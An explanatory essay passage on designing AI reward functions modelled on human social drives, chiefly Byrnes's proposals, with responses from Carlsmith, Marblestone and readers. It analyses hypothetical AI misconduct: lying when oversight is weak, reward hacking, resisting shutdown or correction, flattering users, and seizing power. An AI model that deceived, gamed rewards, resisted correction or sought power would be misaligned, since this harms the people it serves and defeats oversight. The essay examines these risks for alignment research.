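If intelligence doesn't determine what people value, it probably won't determine what an AI values either, and its builders will have to supply its first motives. Byrnes studies human drives largely for this reason. In this section, "on track" means an AI's values and conduct are decent by standards people would endorse.

### Writing a reward function

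Byrnes writes about brain-like AI, a hypothetical system that would build a model of the world, use it to plan, and keep adjusting its desires in response to reward. Its source code would contain a reward function in place of innate drives. Programmers could write any reward function they liked, and Byrnes thinks this choice will affect the AI's safety more than any other. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that a research group already has a powerful, completely callous AI of this kind, and that other groups will have their own within a year or two. The group asks him what reward function to write.

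Byrnes reasons that some people are kind and honest, so a learning system can turn out that way. He would give the AI versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which make people want others to feel good and to think well of them. He would leave out spite, which arises in the simplified formula for social reward, s × a × f, when s is negative for enemies. A programmer could keep s above zero for everyone, so that even a rival's misery would be unpleasant to the AI. Byrnes doesn't expect such an AI to give in to bullies, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims. He is less sure that the rest of the circuit would work without spite. On his theory, people sense what others feel partly by briefly feeling it themselves, so leaving out a major emotion might disrupt the process. Designers might need to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

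To respond to what people feel, the AI would first need concepts of human emotions that the reward function could locate. It could learn them from its own emotions, as people do. Or it could watch many videos, and programmers would then search its network for the concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second method. Software that detects faces and speech could then direct the AI's attention to people. The AI could learn sympathy from videos, but it would also need live conversations because it couldn't win the approval of people in videos. Programmers could decide whose approval counts, which parents can't do for their teenagers.

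Choosing a good idol wouldn't be enough to make the AI honest. If it wants the approval of a man called Hugh, who may sometimes approve of honest answers and sometimes of flattering ones, it is likely to learn to please him by any means that works. Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would give the AI a strong innate dislike of confusion and hope that it came to take pride in working things out and explaining them truthfully, as he believes happened to him. This "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people their options. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the alternatives seem worse to him.

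### Mapping the circuits

Nobody has found the circuit Byrnes wants to imitate, and Marblestone thinks neuroscientists should look for it by mapping brains. He told Patel he wants maps of a whole mouse brain, a human steering subsystem, and the whole brains of several other mammals with different social instincts. Comparing species could show which wiring goes with which instinct.

A Wellcome Trust report put the cost of the first complete wiring map of a mouse brain at several billion dollars. Marblestone and his colleagues are working on technology to reduce this to tens of millions. At $20 million per mouse brain, mapping a human brain, which is about 1,000 times bigger, would still cost $20 billion. Marblestone doesn't think researchers need to map every human neuron, and he estimates the work he has in mind would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

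A wiring map would help answer basic questions, such as how many kinds of reward signal there are, which now take many separate experiments to answer. It wouldn't directly show how strong each connection is or what the animal feels. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Marblestone guesses that transformative AI is about ten years away, and he concedes that the maps would matter little if it came within a couple of years. He also warns in Asterisk that even if we perfectly understood how the human brain steers itself, we might still not know how to steer a superintelligence.

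### Language models and what might replace them

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which work quite differently from the system Byrnes has in mind. Developers first train them to predict a huge amount of human text, then adjust them with reinforcement learning. In the discussion of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls current models "basically fine", mainly because they learned by imitating people. But he expects a brain-like design that doesn't imitate people to overtake these models.

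One version of this expectation, that language models would stall early, was wrong. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), they can carry out many long, complicated tasks without supervision, and they keep improving as developers make them bigger. A more efficient learner could still overtake them, and some investors are betting on that. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has raised over $1 billion for AMI Labs, which is building systems that learn how the world works and plan accordingly. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised a similar sum for Ineffable Intelligence, where he hopes to build AI that learns from its own experience without any human data.

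The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that general AI could arrive soon even if it requires a new design. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. In its usual form, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another t years for the next is T/(T + t). The network design behind language models dates from 2017, so T is 9, and the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. This is very weak evidence because it rests on a single interval. Alexander argues more convincingly that companies will keep improving language models for as long as that works, and that if it stops working, they will already have the computing power to scale up whatever comes next.

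Marblestone concedes that if language models are enough for general AI, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. He may be conceding too much, because developers increasingly train language models with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding them for correct code and proofs. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to weaken the influence of human text on the models over time. A badly chosen reward can then lead to unintended behavior, as when OpenAI researchers trained agents to race boats in a video game and the agents drove in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race.

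Marblestone wants to study the brain for the sake of safety, but he told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". He thinks language models pick up roughly normal human values from what people have written, and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by developing them first. A system that learned only from its own experience would not start with those values, so its reward function would matter much more.

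### How far the human evidence reaches

In surveys and birth registers, most very intelligent people appear to want fairly ordinary things, though people who reason well are slightly less sociable. This evidence doesn't establish that an AI with human drives would keep those drives as it grew more capable, or that a superintelligent AI would care about nobody.

Suppose the correlation between reasoning ability and sociability is about −0.15. The simplest assumption is a straight line, y = −0.15z, where z is reasoning ability and y is average sociability, both in standard deviations from the human mean. But the true relationship could be slightly curved, such as y = −0.15z + cz³, where c is very small.

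| Reasoning ability (z) | Sociability if c = 0.002 | Sociability if c = 0 | Sociability if c = −0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 3 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 10 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

In all three cases, the correlation among people is between −0.14 and −0.16, so a survey of 5,000 people couldn't distinguish them. But at z = 10, one curve predicts an agent more sociable than the average person, and another predicts one with almost no interest in company. A correlation near zero would be no more reassuring, since the relationship could still be slightly curved.

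It isn't clear what z = 10 means, because nobody has ever been ten standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10²³ would be. A better scale of ability would help only a little, because the correlation describes differences among people with much the same brain and the same drives. We can infer little from it about a drive attached to a very different learner.

An AI would also live in very different circumstances from a person. Children acquire their values over many years, in human bodies and among people who learn at about the same speed. Byrnes notes that identical twins who grow up apart in the same country have very similar personalities. But he would expect a twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, to have had quite different goals from Mandela's. An AI's upbringing would differ from Mandela's even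 more than that twin's would.

Rough equality of power helps keep people decent. One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought that the police and our dependence on one another explain more of people's good behaviour than compassion does, and guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep accepting small rewards for hurting distant aliens if nobody could find out. Byrnes agreed. He treats human kindness as proof that kindness is possible and makes no claim about how common it is. That makes his proposal worth investigating, but it doesn't show that an AI with similar drives would probably be kind.

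People have little control over how their values change. Byrnes imagines a man partway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. The man can refuse the drug, but he can't stop age and new friendships from changing him. An AI might be able to edit its own code to stop its desires from changing. That would be welcome if its values were good but disastrous if they were bad, and we can't predict which from how fast human values drift.

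Copies of an AI share the same values, so they can all fail together. If each of 1,000 human guards has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, about ten will be corrupt, and the others can usually stop them. If the guards are instead copies of one AI that has a 1% chance of having bad values, the expected number of bad guards is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are bad. Even if very intelligent people seldom became fanatics, a similarly low rate among AIs could be dangerous, because one fanatical AI could be copied many times.

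### Concern for the wrong beings

Byrnes's first worry is that an AI would feel sympathy for too few things or too many. In his theory, innate detectors reliably lead people to care about their relatives and not about bacteria. Cases in between, such as flies, are doubtful. An AI might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears.

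The boundary also moves. Someone who thinks of bees as tiny machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or learning that their friends care about them. Byrnes speculates that until about 1300–800 BC, realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East, which would help explain why people there fed and dressed their idols. Motives can move the boundary too, since an AI could escape the pain of sympathy by ceasing to regard the sufferer as someone who matters.

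Byrnes is inclined to have the AI care specifically about people. It would treat animals well because people want that, at least when they don't have to give anything up for it. But most people are unwilling to give up meat, so an AI that gave animals only as much weight as its users do would presumably keep factory farms running.

### Honesty and the chance of being caught

People may be honest partly because they might be caught lying. Suppose an agent would gain g by lying and lose c if it were caught, which has probability p. If the risk of being caught is its only reason to be honest, it will lie whenever g > pc. With g = 2 and c = 100, it tells the truth when p is 5%, because the expected loss is 5, and lies when p is 1%, because the expected loss is 1. An AI much more capable than the people checking its work could often bring p close to zero. If it wanted admiration above all, it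 could even alter people's brains to make them adore it.

Pride in honesty adds a penalty, k, for telling the lie itself. The agent then lies only if g > pc + k, and k doesn't shrink as the agent gets better at hiding its lies. But ordinary training may not produce this kind of pride. An AI in training gets a bad reaction for misleading someone only if that person notices. "Don't get caught" fits that experience better than "don't mislead", and Byrnes is fairly sure that the AI would learn it first, so ending the training early wouldn't help.

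Making the AI more afraid of being caught wouldn't help much either, because a cautious AI with no objection to deceiving people would wait until it had a better plan.

### When sympathy is too strong

An AI with sympathy and nothing to restrain it would try to make people feel as good as possible. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel pleasure. To prevent this, Byrnes relies on Approval Reward, which would make the AI proud of respecting people's wishes. He argues that extremely strong sympathy would override everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful and safe, though he doesn't know which.

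The safe range for the strength of an AI's sympathy might be very narrow, and it might change. Suppose an AI scores each plan as w × happiness + approval, where w is the strength of its sympathy. Leaving people free yields happiness of 10 and approval of 5. Drugging them yields happiness of 1,000 and approval of −50. The AI will drug them if 1,000w − 50 is more than 10w + 5, which means w above about 0.056. If a new drug raises the happiness to 1,000,000 and approval stays at −50, the AI will drug people if w is above about 0.000055, so a strength that was safe before the new drug may be far too high afterwards.

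One remedy would be to have the AI reject any plan that people would strongly disapprove of, however much happiness it would produce. But the AI might still reach the same result slowly, by nudging people's norms until they no longer disapproved. Byrnes replies that an AI proud of respecting people could notice itself doing this and stop. He thinks human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead. Planning ahead helps only if the AI's pride extends to the distant effects of its actions.

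### The two dilemmas

Suppose people label an AI's answers as honest or dishonest, and the AI learns to like honesty and dislike dishonesty. If it keeps learning from the labels forever, it will come to like whatever earns a good label. Byrnes's crude example is an AI that needs good feedback from people and gets it by kidnapping their families. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once someone aims at it. New technology makes the problem worse by creating ways to earn a good label that the labels' designers never considered.

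If the AI stops learning from the labels, it keeps the feelings it has, but its concepts change as it learns more about the world. Suppose it has learned to value being helpful, and now meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom it could talk out of his faith. He might be happier afterwards, but he would hate the idea now. Until now, helping people has meant both making them happier and respecting their wishes, and nothing in the AI's training shows which matters more. A person would think it over and consult their own reactions. Byrnes isn't sure what the AI would do. It might choose more or less at random, do nothing, or form new concepts that it didn't care about.

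He thinks this danger is easy to overlook because a phrase like "human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good". We use our own social instincts to judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing, so it seems obvious how the phrase applies. An AI without those instincts would have only the old examples to guide it. One reader added that an AI could have both problems at once, exploiting some of its rewards while misapplying what it had learned from others.

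The second dilemma is whether to make an AI's values permanent. If its designers make it permanently opposed to torture, they gain some assurance about the future. But permanent values rule out moral progress, and they may fail when the world changes. If designers in ancient Egypt had been able to make an AI's values permanent, they would presumably have included the worship of Ra. If designers instead leave the AI's values open, nobody can predict whether it will still object to torture after a century of new arguments and inventions.

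### Byrnes's choice and the replies

Byrnes would tentatively let the AI keep learning from reward and leave its values open, since human societies already live with those risks. An AI that mostly gives advice should also face fewer upheavals, at least at first, than one that remakes the world directly. But this only delays the problem, because thinking hard about philosophy could overturn the AI's concepts before it had built anything.

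He also expects the AI to look ahead and protect the values that matter most to it, as he protects his own by not smoking. That safeguard is only as good as the values the AI has when it starts protecting them. It would also bring back the problem of fixed values, with the AI choosing which values become fixed.

Byrnes believes that protecting the world from a dangerous AI may require drastic measures, and he doubts that people would accept them just because another AI recommended them. An AI persuasive enough to change their minds could probably also convince them of false things. He has considered letting the advising AI act on its own instead, but then its idea of a good future would have to be almost exactly right.

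A reader suggested making AIs averse to risk, so that they would accept a small, certain payment instead of gambling on taking over. Byrnes answered with a case in which a rival AI will destroy everyone unless someone stops it. Suppose an AI that rebels has a 50% chance of ruling the universe and a 50% chance of being destroyed. If it gives honest advice instead, it gets $500 and survives if people follow the advice, and is destroyed if they don't. If there is only a 30% chance that people will follow it, rebelling is more likely to succeed and better rewarded, and failure is equally bad either way, so no amount of risk aversion would make the AI prefer to give honest advice. The reader replied that the training is cheap, so perhaps every company would adopt it and there would be no rival, though this would work only if every company did.

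Another reader questioned whether an AI's dislike of lying would last. An AI with ambitious plans and an immediate dislike of lying might find a way to stop feeling the dislike, just as someone whose quickest way to work goes through a smelly passage might put on a mask rather than take a longer route. Byrnes hopes that pride would prevent this, because people care about the whole story of their lives and about what sort of influence they are in the world. An AI with that kind of pride would see losing its honesty as a bad turn in the story. His answer is only partly convincing, because people also talk themselves out of their scruples.

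A third reader argued that designers should raise an AI as parents raise a child. *endogenous alignment*, a post that endorses Byrnes's research, points out that teaching a small child not to hit works because of instincts the child already has. Byrnes agrees that upbringing matters, but he thinks no upbringing could make up for a bad enough reward function.

### Safe without being human-like

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a safe AI has to share human motives at all. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives, that the future these AIs would like best would be worthless to us, and that a superintelligent AI would take over the world to bring that future about.

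Carlsmith accepts that an AI's drives may well be strange, and that a powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong goals as hard as it could would leave a future nearly worthless to people. But he thinks the aim should be to build AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, not to get an AI's favourite future exactly right. Even an AI with perfect goals would have a reason to take over, since that would help it achieve them. An AI might want power a little and still refuse it because it disliked the methods it would need, feared failure or was satisfied with what it had.

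Carlsmith illustrates this with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout an AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. An AI that cared about schmonesty could still be safe if the two also agreed whenever it had a real chance to seize power. People differ slightly over what counts as a lie, and we can still trust many of them. Similarly, software for recognising cats is often reliable on new photographs, even though it makes mistakes no person would make. Carlsmith suspects that finding the most cat-like image possible would require a far more accurate concept of a cat, and that pursuing an ideal future leaves similarly little room for error.

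An AI would still have to meet a very high standard to be safe. Suppose schmonesty differs from honesty in one unusual case in 1,000. After 1,000 independent unusual cases, the chance of at least one difference is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only one difference in 100 led to an attempt to seize power, the chance of at least one attempt across those cases would be about 1%. That would be far too high if a single attempt could succeed, even though Carlsmith is right that strange behaviour is not the same as disaster.

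Carlsmith recognises further problems. An AI that won't lie might find a way to take power without lying. An absolute ban on lying could make it so cautious about any risk of lying that it became useless. Strange motives also make an AI's conduct in new situations harder to predict. He calls relying on such motives in a superintelligence "extremely scary". His argument is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, whereas Byrnes's scenario assumes that much more powerful systems will soon follow, so the two disagree less than it may seem.

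Carlsmith and Byrnes differ more over obedience. People generally resist being killed or having their values changed by force, so an AI with human-like motives might refuse to be shut down or corrected. Carlsmith therefore wants an AI that accepts correction. Byrnes worries that an obedient assistant would flatter people, because most people don't think it helpful to keep arguing with someone who is mistaken. Carlsmith's approach seems safer when people can check the AI's work, since they can correct its errors. Byrnes's worry is more serious for advice that nobody can check until it is too late.

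### What each view recommends to a designer

A designer who believes that reasoning frees people from evolved drives has to decide whether that freedom is good. On Singer's account, the designer should focus on making the AI reason well about ethics and let its values change, hoping that its concern will widen. The human evidence gives little reason to rely on this, since good reasoners who believe in helping strangers don't reliably give more. If Charlton or bhauth is right that abstract thinking leads people astray, the designer should increase the AI's abilities in small steps and check its values after each one.

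If Byrnes is right, the first task is to work out the reward function. He next plans to study how differences in the strength of people's innate drives shape adult personality. He hopes to learn why some people sincerely care about the truth while others tell people what they want to hear, and to choose an AI's settings accordingly. Mapping the brain's steering subsystem would serve the same purpose.

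If values are mostly concepts that people learn along with their language, as Millidge thinks, then what an AI reads and whom it talks to matter more than its innate rewards. The designer should then choose its reading carefully, teach it to reason about morality in words, and train it to act on its conclusions as well as state them. One person replying to Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* would even prefer a ruler with the morality of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, to a person chosen at random.

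Byrnes expects critics to cite Millidge's essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* and point out that language models give sensible answers about whether a bizarre future would be good for people. He replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these futures aren't really new to the models. This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to his own proposal, since human social instincts have never faced a truly new world either. On the cultural view, an AI could also inherit its culture's moral errors. An AI that learned its morality from Roman texts would probably have accepted slavery, and our own texts may contain equally serious errors that we haven't noticed.

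Designers can also run an experiment that nobody could run on people. They could give the same reward function to a series of increasingly capable small AI systems, train each one several times from different random starting points, and observe how it treats simulated people when it has power over them. If the systems became less considerate as their ability rose, that would support bhauth's conjecture far more directly than any survey of gifted people. If they stayed considerate, designers would still have to extrapolate to systems too capable to test safely, but from a much wider range of ability than humans span.
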